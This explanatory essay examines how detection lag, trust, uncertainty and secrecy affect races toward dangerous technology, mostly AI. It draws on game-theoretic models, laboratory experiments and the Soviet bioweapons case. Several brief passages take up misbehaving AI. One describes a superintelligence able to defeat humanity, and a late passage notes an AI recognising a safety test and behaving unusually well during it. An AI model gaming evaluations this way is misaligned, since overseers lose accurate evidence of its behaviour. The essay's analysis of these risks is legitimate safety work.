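Fast detection keeps this war short. With an average lag of 0.1 units, the payoff is about 9.5 for stopping second and about 8.9 for stopping first, so a firm gains about 0.6 by outlasting its rival. While both firms delay, each loses about 7.5 per unit of time, so holding out for even a tenth of a unit would lose more than the firm could gain. The gain shrinks in proportion to the lag, and so does the time it is worth holding out. The expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is therefore of order 1/ω, so when detection is fast, halving the lag roughly halves the upper bound on it.

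The general proof is conservative. In this example, it guarantees a limit on the expected overshoot only when the average lag is below about 0.05 units. At an average lag of 0.01 units, the limit is about 0.18 units.

### How far each side trusts the other

So far, each firm has known that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. A firm's trust is the odds it gives that its rival is not this type.

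If two firms are both willing to halt, one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out, or both can stop at an agreed time without waiting for proof. When detection is slow, stopping together usually requires less trust, because a firm that expects its willing rival to stop on time doesn't have to wait for that rival to find out that it has stopped.

With low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. With medium trust, stopping together at the agreed moment is an equilibrium, but so is racing for ever, since neither firm will stop first. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so an endless race between two willing firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium. If trust is expressed as odds, the probability of such a race is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed for stopping first to the actual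 odds. For example, if the actual odds are twice those needed, the probability is at most one-quarter.

Faster detection can make a joint stop less likely before it makes one more likely. A firm that has promised to stop at noon can instead keep racing until it sees its rival stop. If it would learn of the stop within minutes, it loses little by waiting and is protected against a rival that never stops. But its rival can reason the same way, and then neither stops. If the news took years to arrive, waiting would mean years of danger, so a firm might prefer to keep its promise. When detection is very fast, a firm can stop first with little risk, and its rival can then follow.

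The first column below uses the paper's example, with odds of 0.09, or about an 8 per cent chance, that the rival is willing to stop. The second column uses the same formulas with a milder hazard, less patient firms and much greater trust.

| | Hazard 1, discount rate 0.1, 8 per cent trust | Hazard 0.6, discount rate 0.3, 60 per cent trust |
|---|---|---|
| Willing firms can stop together at an agreed moment | Average lag above 2.3 | Average lag above 2.9 |
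| Every equilibrium is an endless race | 0.56 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Stopping first is worthwhile | Below 0.56 | Below 1.1 |

In the milder example, the harmful range affects firms that put the chance of a willing rival between about 57 and 70 per cent, which is a plausible level of trust between wary competitors. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a fixed date. On the paper's own numbers, the range seems to matter less, because it affects only firms that put the chance between about 7 and 12 per cent.

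Even instant detection cannot fully replace trust. In the paper's example, firms that saw each other's decisions instantly would still race for ever if each gave its rival less than about a 5 per cent chance of being willing to stop. In the milder example, the threshold is about 27 per cent. Trust just above these thresholds gives only a weak guarantee that two willing firms will stop. At 8 per cent trust in the first example, their chance of racing for ever is at most 30 per cent with instant detection.

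Negotiators can reduce the need for anyone to sign first by making each commitment depend on the others, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. But each member must still decide whether to keep its promise before it has seen whether the others keep theirs.

### Hidden progress and an agreed pace

Firms that agree to go slowly must keep confirming each other's speed for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas they need to confirm a stop only once. Fudenberg and Koh study such agreements in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where pacing firms move at *g*, the speed of safety work, and full speed is 1. A firm that cheats gains ground on both its rival and the safety threshold.

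AI companies use models internally before they release them, so outsiders may not know how far a company has got. The paper represents this by a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, a capability becomes visible, earns profits or creates danger only once it is deployed.

A cheater can therefore develop at full speed for *L* units of time before its rival sees anything, which puts the cheater ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot close the gap because the cheater is already moving as fast as the rival can. If the lag is two years and *g* is one-half, the rival would remain one year of full-speed work behind.

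Whether cheating pays depends on the hazard that the firms face once they are beyond the safety threshold. If it is constant, there are three cases:

1. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. No agreement to pace can last, however short the lag.
2. When the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*. The threat of a race deters cheating only if the rival can respond before the cheater has gained too much.
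3. When the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last at any lag, because a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never responded.

Fudenberg and Koh give the formula for the critical lag but no worked value, so the figures here are a separate calculation from it. Take α = 0.5, β = 0.25, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.3. The boundaries between the cases are then hazards of 0.125 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.2, a cheater's payoff has two parts:

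*B*(*L*) = 8(1 − e^(−0.125*L*)) + 4e^(−0.125*L*) = 8 − 4e^(−0.125*L*)

The first part is what the cheater earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns after the rival starts to race. The total is 4 if the rival responds at once and approaches 8 as the lag, *L*, grows without limit. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 5.71. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when *L* is about 4.5, so firms can sustain pacing at shorter lags but not at longer ones.

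The critical lag changes quickly with the hazard:

| Hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 0.24 | 12.2 |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Faster safety work helps too. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the hazard stays at 0.2, pacing can last at any lag. Pacing then slows the firms less, so they have less to gain by cheating.

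In the second case, the firms need feedback about each other, because only the prospect of discovery keeps them from secretly continuing. In the third, they need to know only that the technology is dangerous enough. Disclosure matters most when the danger is serious but a firm could still profit from running the technology alone. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could then help by revealing progress before deployment.

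Even a very high hazard does not guarantee restraint. At any positive lag, racing together is also an equilibrium, because one firm cannot make the world safer by slowing down while its rival continues at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh give another example, without a lag, in which a leader faces a rival that always races. The leader would earn 0.3396 by keeping to the safe pace until the rival caught up and 0.3448 by racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of less than 2 per cent.

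### When knowing more about a rival increases the danger

Prompt news can also end a race without cooperation, by making one side give up. Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed this in a 1983 article on patent races. If each firm sees the other's progress at once, a small lead can settle the race. The follower knows that the leader will match any increase in effort, so it has no reason to keep spending, and the leader can then slow down. If the news is late, the follower can overtake before the leader notices, so both firms have a reason to keep spending.

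In that model, late news intensifies competition, much as it does in the models with a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each choosing once how much speed to give up for safety. It reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of news, finding that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

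A simple case of their model shows why. Two teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each chooses a level of precautions, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precautions. Each team considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows either team's capability, each team sets its precautions at one-half. Taking fewer would improve its chance of winning, but not by enough to make up for the extra danger. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent. If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader sets its precautions equal to its lead. If it took more, the follower could cut its own precautions, win, and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The average gap between two randomly drawn capabilities is one-third, so the average chance of disaster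 rises to 67 per cent.

Information makes some races safer. A team that discovers a lead of 0.8 can reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, while a team that discovers a lead of 0.1 will accept a 90 per cent chance. Close races are more common than runaway ones in this example, so openness increases the danger on average. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

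A closer race can also be less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state does not take the gamble unless it catches up. But if they are bitter enemies and the weaker state is not too far behind, it may cut corners because it sees no other way to win. The paper compares this state to a runner who is close enough to win by cheating but not by running. In this case, the shared danger falls if the weaker state catches up.

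The papers reach different conclusions partly because their competitors receive different information. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to learn what their rivals have decided to do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn how strong their rivals are and then each makes a single choice about safety, so no team can stop and wait for another to respond. "Rival feedback" covers both kinds of information, and an inspection may supply both. For example, an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has stopped may also reveal that it was a month from overtaking everyone else. Competitors who want a halt would do better with checks that confirm the stop and disclose as little as possible about how far ahead or behind each competitor is.

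### What people did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond when they can see exactly what a rival is doing. The researchers recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person running a company. In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. After each round, both could see the choices, positions, earnings and risk each had built up.

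The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. In each round, participants also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4.

Unsafe choices increased the chance that a participant who won or tied would lose everything. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the full risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

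The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

Among 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, the clearest other pattern was that participants copied their rivals. When a participant was level with their rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the statistical model. The effect was statistically significant in both full versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002).

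The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version (*p* = 0.048) and 21 per cent in the other (*p* = 0.113). Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual standard, and only barely. But when a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

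These findings were exploratory, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. They also do not show cause and effect, because a rival's last move reflects everything that happened earlier in the race, including the participant's own choices.

The copying is still relevant to a halt, since participants had immediate and accurate news of each other and used it to follow bad examples as well as good ones. But the experiment does not test Fudenberg and Koh's models, because nobody could stop the race and one company's recklessness could not destroy the other. Mutual recklessness even earned more per round than mutual caution. Replacing the participants with software would not settle the matter, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that advanced language models follow extreme policies in this kind of race.

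### How much depends on the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh use only two firms in both models, but they explain that the ceiling under instant observation would hold for any number, since each firm that stops can expect the rest to follow one after another. Delay and distrust, however, get worse as the number of firms grows. If five rivals find out independently that a firm has stopped, the average wait for the last of them is 2.3 times as long as for a single rival. If each is 90 per cent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59 per cent.

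In the first model, stopping is permanent. If firms could start again, the argument for the ceiling would fail. A threat to resume might keep a race going beyond the ceiling, but it might also help firms agree to stop well below it. In the second model, firms can resume, and fear of a renewed race keeps them to a safe pace when the hazard is in the middle range. Real competitors can usually reverse a pause, so the exact ceiling is less useful than the broader result that slow detection makes restraint harder.

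The first model also assumes that danger disappears when development stops. If the existing technology instead remains just as hazardous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then continues until its gain α is no greater than the growth of the hazard divided by *r* + λ, where λ is the current hazard. Suppose α is 0.5, *r* is 0.1 and the hazard grows by 0.1 per unit of time. The firm stops at a hazard of 0.05, because 0.1/0.15 is about 0.67, but continues at a hazard of 0.3, because 0.1/0.4 is only 0.25. At the higher hazard, it already expects to lose so much that a little more danger hardly matters. Such firms would have no reason to stop if a severe danger arrived early and then stayed constant.

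One condition for the paper's results on trust is that *r* exceeds α − β. The paper's numerical example breaks this condition, which seems harmless because the payoffs remain finite when the hazard is above α. The milder example in the table on trust meets the condition and has the same harmful range.

In both models, a disaster costs firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Governments and most executives presumably do care, so in this respect the models are too pessimistic. But some competitors may want a lead for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes states that measure their security by their own capability minus a multiple of their rival's. Such a state is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it has no reason to stop even if it learns promptly that its rival has.

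Whether self-interest gives a country reason to stop depends on how much there is to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, the loser of a safe race does almost as well as the winner, so a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. If *W* is close to 1, losing safely is almost as bad as a disaster, so the country has much more reason to risk disaster to win.

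The most demanding assumption may be that both firms know the hazard and agree about it. Fudenberg and Koh call the type that never stops "crazy", but a rational firm would also never stop if it thought the technology was safe. With α at 0.5, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 gains by continuing whatever its rival does, though it looks reckless to a rival that puts the hazard at 1. Learning sooner that its rival has stopped will not persuade this firm to stop, because it would need evidence that the technology is more dangerous than it thinks.

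## Dangers that give no signal before the limit is crossed

A competitor that thinks its technology is safe may change its mind after an accident, but some technologies might cause no accident until one that nobody survives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the last, except the top rung, which explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

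Suppose the explosive rung is equally likely to be any of the first ten. A company that cares only about its expected wealth, and counts an explosion as losing all of it, will accept any step with a risk below 80 per cent, because at 80 per cent the fivefold gain exactly offsets the one-in-five chance of survival. The risk of the next step stays below that level until the company has climbed nine rungs, so it plans to climb nine, with a 90 per cent chance of setting off the explosion on the way. Nothing on the lower rungs gives it a reason to stop sooner. Even if it does stop, its rivals can keep climbing and set off the explosion, which would kill everyone.

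### Only one attempt

Engineers mostly make technologies safe by studying what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not work for a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Developers can examine and correct an AI while it is too weak to defeat them, but it must already be safe by the time it is strong enough to kill everyone, because a failure then would leave nobody to correct it. They must therefore learn everything they need from weaker systems and rely on those lessons for a system that, unlike the weaker ones, could kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach after launch. Some probes fail because of conditions that the tests did not reproduce.

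Nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone, but people dispute whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Engineers also get only one attempt at opening a particular suspension bridge, yet these bridges rarely fall, because engineers can use well-tested theory to predict how the full-sized bridge will behave from a small model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers have no such theory, since they train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and understand little of what goes on inside them.

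The argument also depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that could defeat humanity and those that could not. If an AI needed years to take over, or had to compete with other AIs of similar strength, its first attempt might fail and leave people able to respond.

### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a more general argument about all technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care.

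Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or something equally bad. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

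Many of the technologies Nick Bostrom imagines in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" would give some warning. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the first ruined city would alert everybody, although by then the recipe might be impossible to suppress. Other dangers could build up unseen, as in his worse version of global warming, where greenhouse gases accumulate for years with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up.

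The purest case of missing feedback is what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk so great that discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. He uses the term only when the competitors would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Treaties and inspections would not help them, since each would be glad to learn that the others were continuing.

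He contrasts this with a race in which the competitors know part of the danger. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years of study to find out whether it would. They would have wanted everyone to wait. But they feared a German bomb, so they might have tested theirs anyway.

The Manhattan Project faced a version of this problem. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb would explode with a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of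 the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute, but the other also added to the yield. Fallout from the test poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In both cases scientists had to rely on calculation, and fortunately they made the serious error in the second. Bostrom points out that a hidden flaw in an analysis can be much more likely than the disaster the analysis rules out. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is wrong, and the true risk would then be 1 per cent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated figure.

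### What a run of safe steps shows

Humanity has drawn many balls from Bostrom's urn without finding a black one. This could be luck, as he says, or evidence that black balls are rare. Two simple calculations show how the same record can support opposite conclusions.

Suppose exactly one of ten steps is fatal, and each is equally likely to be the one. The first step carries a risk of 10 per cent. After five safe steps, the fatal one must be among the remaining five, so the next step carries a risk of 20 per cent. The risk rises with each step the competitors survive.

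Now suppose that every step carries the same unknown risk, *p*. Someone with a uniform prior starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. This is 1/6 for five steps and 1/7 for six, so after surviving five, they should estimate a 6/7 chance of surviving the sixth. Their estimate of the risk has fallen from 1/2 before the first step to 1/7.

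| Safe steps so far | Risk of the next step if one of ten is fatal | Risk of the next step if all share the same unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 8 | 50% | 10% |

If two people each hold one of these assumptions and reason correctly, then after four safe steps they agree exactly about the danger of the next one, even though one has grown steadily more worried and the other steadily more relaxed.

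The uniform prior exaggerates the contrast because it starts at 50 per cent. A fairer comparison starts both estimates at 10 per cent, which the second would reach after eight safe steps. After five more safe steps, the second estimate falls to 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent, while the first rises to 20 per cent. These five steps are weak evidence about which assumption is right, because the chance of surviving them was 50 per cent under the first and 64 per cent under the second. Somebody who initially gave the two assumptions equal weight would now favour the second by only 56 to 44, and would put the risk of the next step at 12.5 per cent.

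There may also be no fatal step. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and a 50 per cent chance that one of ten steps is fatal, with each step equally likely to be the one. After nine safe steps, they should be 91 per cent confident that no step is fatal. But the risk of the tenth step is 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first. A developer can therefore be right that each success makes the technology look safer, and a critic can also be right that each step is more dangerous than the last.

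People need some understanding of how the technology works to choose between the assumptions. If each step makes a system more powerful, it is hard to defend the assumption that all steps carry the same risk. But the risk in the first calculation rises quickly only if the limit is close. If the fatal step could be any of 1,000, five safe steps raise the risk of the next step only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 995.

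### What survivors can learn from the past

The historical record may also be misleading. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes partly from how often past impacts and eruptions occurred. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this method systematically underestimates the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers. If an asteroid had ended all life on Earth, nobody would be here to find its crater. They call the part of possible history that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

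For example, suppose there are a million inhabited planets. In any century each has a 20 per cent chance of a giant eruption, and half of these eruptions kill everyone on the planet. After ten centuries, about 349,000 planets are still inhabited. Among planets that survive a given century, ten had an eruption for every 80 that did not, so the survivors' records show eruptions in about 11 per cent of centuries, a little more than half the true rate.

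Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that survival is itself evidence that fatal events are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose the historians on one planet find a single eruption in ten centuries, and want to know whether the true rate is 10 or 20 per cent. They know that half of all eruptions are fatal. Their evidence has two parts:

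| | If the rate is 10% | If the rate is 20% | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving ten centuries | 60% | 35% | 10%, by 1.72 to 1 |
| Chance that a survivor's record shows one eruption | 32% | 38% | 20%, by 1.19 to 1 |
| Both together | 19% | 13% | 10%, by 1.44 to 1 |

If eruptions had never killed anyone, a record with one eruption in ten centuries would also favour the lower rate by 1.44 to 1. The historians can therefore use their record without adjusting it. Thomas thinks earlier writers focused on the second row and neglected the first.

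Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample. In Thomas's example, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns little about the diet, because he was bound to find living people. But if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence that the diet was healthy.

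In a 2005 article that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Bostrom treat humanity more like the first group. They argue that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often others perish, so they estimate the danger from when habitable planets form. Thomas replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. His argument is persuasive, at least for a danger whose rate is constant.

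Past survival is less reassuring about new technologies, because their records are short. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 3.7 per cent since 1945, the world would still have had about a one-in-20 chance of avoiding it for 80 years. That risk has also changed as arsenals and warning systems changed. For a technology that gets more powerful every year, such change is a bigger problem than the anthropic shadow, because even a perfect record would describe weaker versions of the technology.

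### When nobody can locate the limit

Competitors may agree that a limit exists without knowing where it is. Economists have studied this in climate change experiments where groups pay to avoid crossing a tipping point. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups cooperated well when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. When its location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

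Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how the degree of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation, using 50 groups of ten students in Germany. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students could exchange non-binding proposals and pledges.

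With a threshold of 150, the group is safe if everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each student then finishes with €32.50, including a fixed endowment. If nobody buys any chips, each finishes with €16.

The wider the range of possible thresholds, the less a single chip within that range is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, and the group has already bought 140 chips. One more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which saves its buyer an average of €0.75. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return, so a selfish student won't buy it, even though it saves the whole group an average of €7.50. If the range is 145 to 155, each extra chip within it saves the buyer an average of €1.50 and is worth buying. A selfish student will stop buying expensive chips within the range if it is wider than 15/0.95, or about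 15.8 chips.

| Possible location of the threshold | Average saving to the buyer from one more chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | All or nothing | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
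| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, and one with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation returned only when the students knew the threshold to within about 3 per cent either way, rather than improving gradually as their information got better. A group that did a great deal of research and narrowed its uncertainty from 50 chips either way to ten would still have failed. Students beyond the dividing line bought some chips, though a purely selfish player would have bought none. Trust also collapsed, and players increasingly used their pledges to encourage others to pay.

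Everyone in this game had the same information from the start, but real competitors might begin in ignorance and get a warning on the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment with 240 people in groups of six, each given $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

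Among groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent reached it. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Of those that received no further news, 30 per cent reached $120, compared with 40 per cent of those that received a surprise message halfway through narrowing the range to between $84 and $156. When a more precise message gave a range of $108 to $132, 70 per cent reached $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), although the precise message clearly increased payments in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

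A warning can also show that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell also tested this case, with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups began with an expected threshold of 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was near 150. They contributed much more afterwards, but only 28 per cent of them reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Neither rate was significantly better than the 28 per cent among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the beginning.

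By then the groups had little room to catch up, because five players could pay at most 100 tokens between them in the remaining five rounds. A group that had paid 60 by the halfway point, roughly what the researchers' model predicted, needed 90 of those 100 to reach a threshold of 150. Even when groups knew from the start that the threshold was 150, only 64 per cent succeeded.

Other studies agree only in part. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did worst when they did not know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, as is usual with a new technology. But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that some experiments have found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020), 256 Colombian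 fishers played a fishing game and on average kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. People who depend on a shared resource may have habits or relationships that students lack.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* may report the experiment most relevant to a technological race. When group members' payments were added together, uncertainty about the threshold did not affect how much they paid. But it seriously harmed cooperation under a "weakest link" rule, in which nobody could make up for a member who paid too little. A halt works like the weakest-link rule, because one competitor that keeps going can cross the limit for everyone. Non-binding pledges helped under both rules, especially the weakest-link rule.

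All these players also knew that a threshold existed and agreed on how much they would lose by crossing it, whereas competitors in a race may dispute both. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so competitors who doubt that a limit exists would presumably cooperate less than these groups did.

### Whether accidents come first

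In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there would be warning signs before AI became dangerous. They say AI affects the world mainly through people's use of it, and organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove reliable at less important work before anyone gave it control of something important. If it took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense, it would fail during that earlier work, and the failures would be small enough to learn from.

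Self-driving cars fit this account, because one accident that seriously injured one person was enough to stop a company. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a dangerous technology would produce warning signs, a record free of serious accidents is reassuring. Suppose a technology has an even chance of having a hidden fatal limit, and that a safe one would cause no serious accidents. If a dangerous one would cause a serious accident nine times out of ten before reaching its limit, a clean record reduces the chance of a hidden limit from 50 to 9 per cent. If it would do so only one time in ten, the chance is still 47 per cent. The two sides can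 therefore draw different conclusions from the same record because they disagree about how likely a dangerous technology is to have caused a serious accident by now.

Their account relies on competitors testing systems on minor tasks before major ones, but a company that fears losing a race may skip this stage. It also relies on accidents leading to action, but governments took decades to stop the use of asbestos and leaded petrol, which caused illness and death early on. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that weaker AI systems will have accidents, because they doubt that fixing those accidents will make a much stronger system safe. Further successes or minor accidents, including the AI security incidents of 2026, therefore cannot settle the argument.

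Developers could provide better evidence by recording, before each new generation of AI, what faults they expect it to have, how serious those faults will be, and which existing repairs will still work. If the predictions held through several large increases in capability, this would support Narayanan and Kapoor, because it would mean that small failures are a reliable guide to larger ones. If new kinds of failure kept appearing without smaller versions first, or if repairs stopped working as systems got stronger, this would strengthen the case for a hidden limit. A surprise like Castle Bravo would count as a failed prediction even if nobody was hurt.

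The speed of adoption is easier to check. Researchers could record how much access organisations give new systems and how long each system worked on low-risk tasks first. If that period is shrinking, there is less time for the early accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

These tests would take several generations of AI to complete, and they would still cover only systems weaker than the one in dispute. Competitors may have to decide before the results are in, as biologists did in 1974 when they paused some genetic engineering experiments that had not yet harmed anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by concentrating it in a few hands. They prefer measures that help society withstand and recover from accidents. These would help if the worst accident is survivable, but they would not protect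 anyone from the disaster at the top of Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder.

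## Feedback cut off by secrecy, deception and lost means of inspection

In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The next month they signed SALT I, which limited their launchers for long-range missiles. Each country could check the missile limits by satellite, and both largely kept to them. Nobody could check compliance with the germ weapons ban from outside, and the Soviet Union had already decided to expand its programme.

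A weapons programme leaves traces that a rival could find, unlike a danger that gives no warning. A competitor can cut off this feedback by hiding the activity or planting false signals. Feedback can also disappear without any concealment, when the technology reaches a stage where a forbidden version looks the same from outside as a permitted one. Feedback about harm can be cut off too, for example if an AI system recognises a safety test and behaves unusually well during it.

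### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention might have turned this into a halt by both countries. Britain's draft banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to the historian Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

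Leitenberg writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971. According to an NDU Press account (2016), the new programme used genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Its first deputy director, Ken Alibek, later said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme by the late 1980s, and that the armed forces kept a stock of 20 tonnes of smallpox.

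Many of these people thought the United States had a secret programme too. Alibek wrote that he did not become certain they were wrong until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them derelict or used for other work. Nixon had announced the end of the American programme 22 years earlier, but Soviet scientists had no good way to confirm it without inspections.

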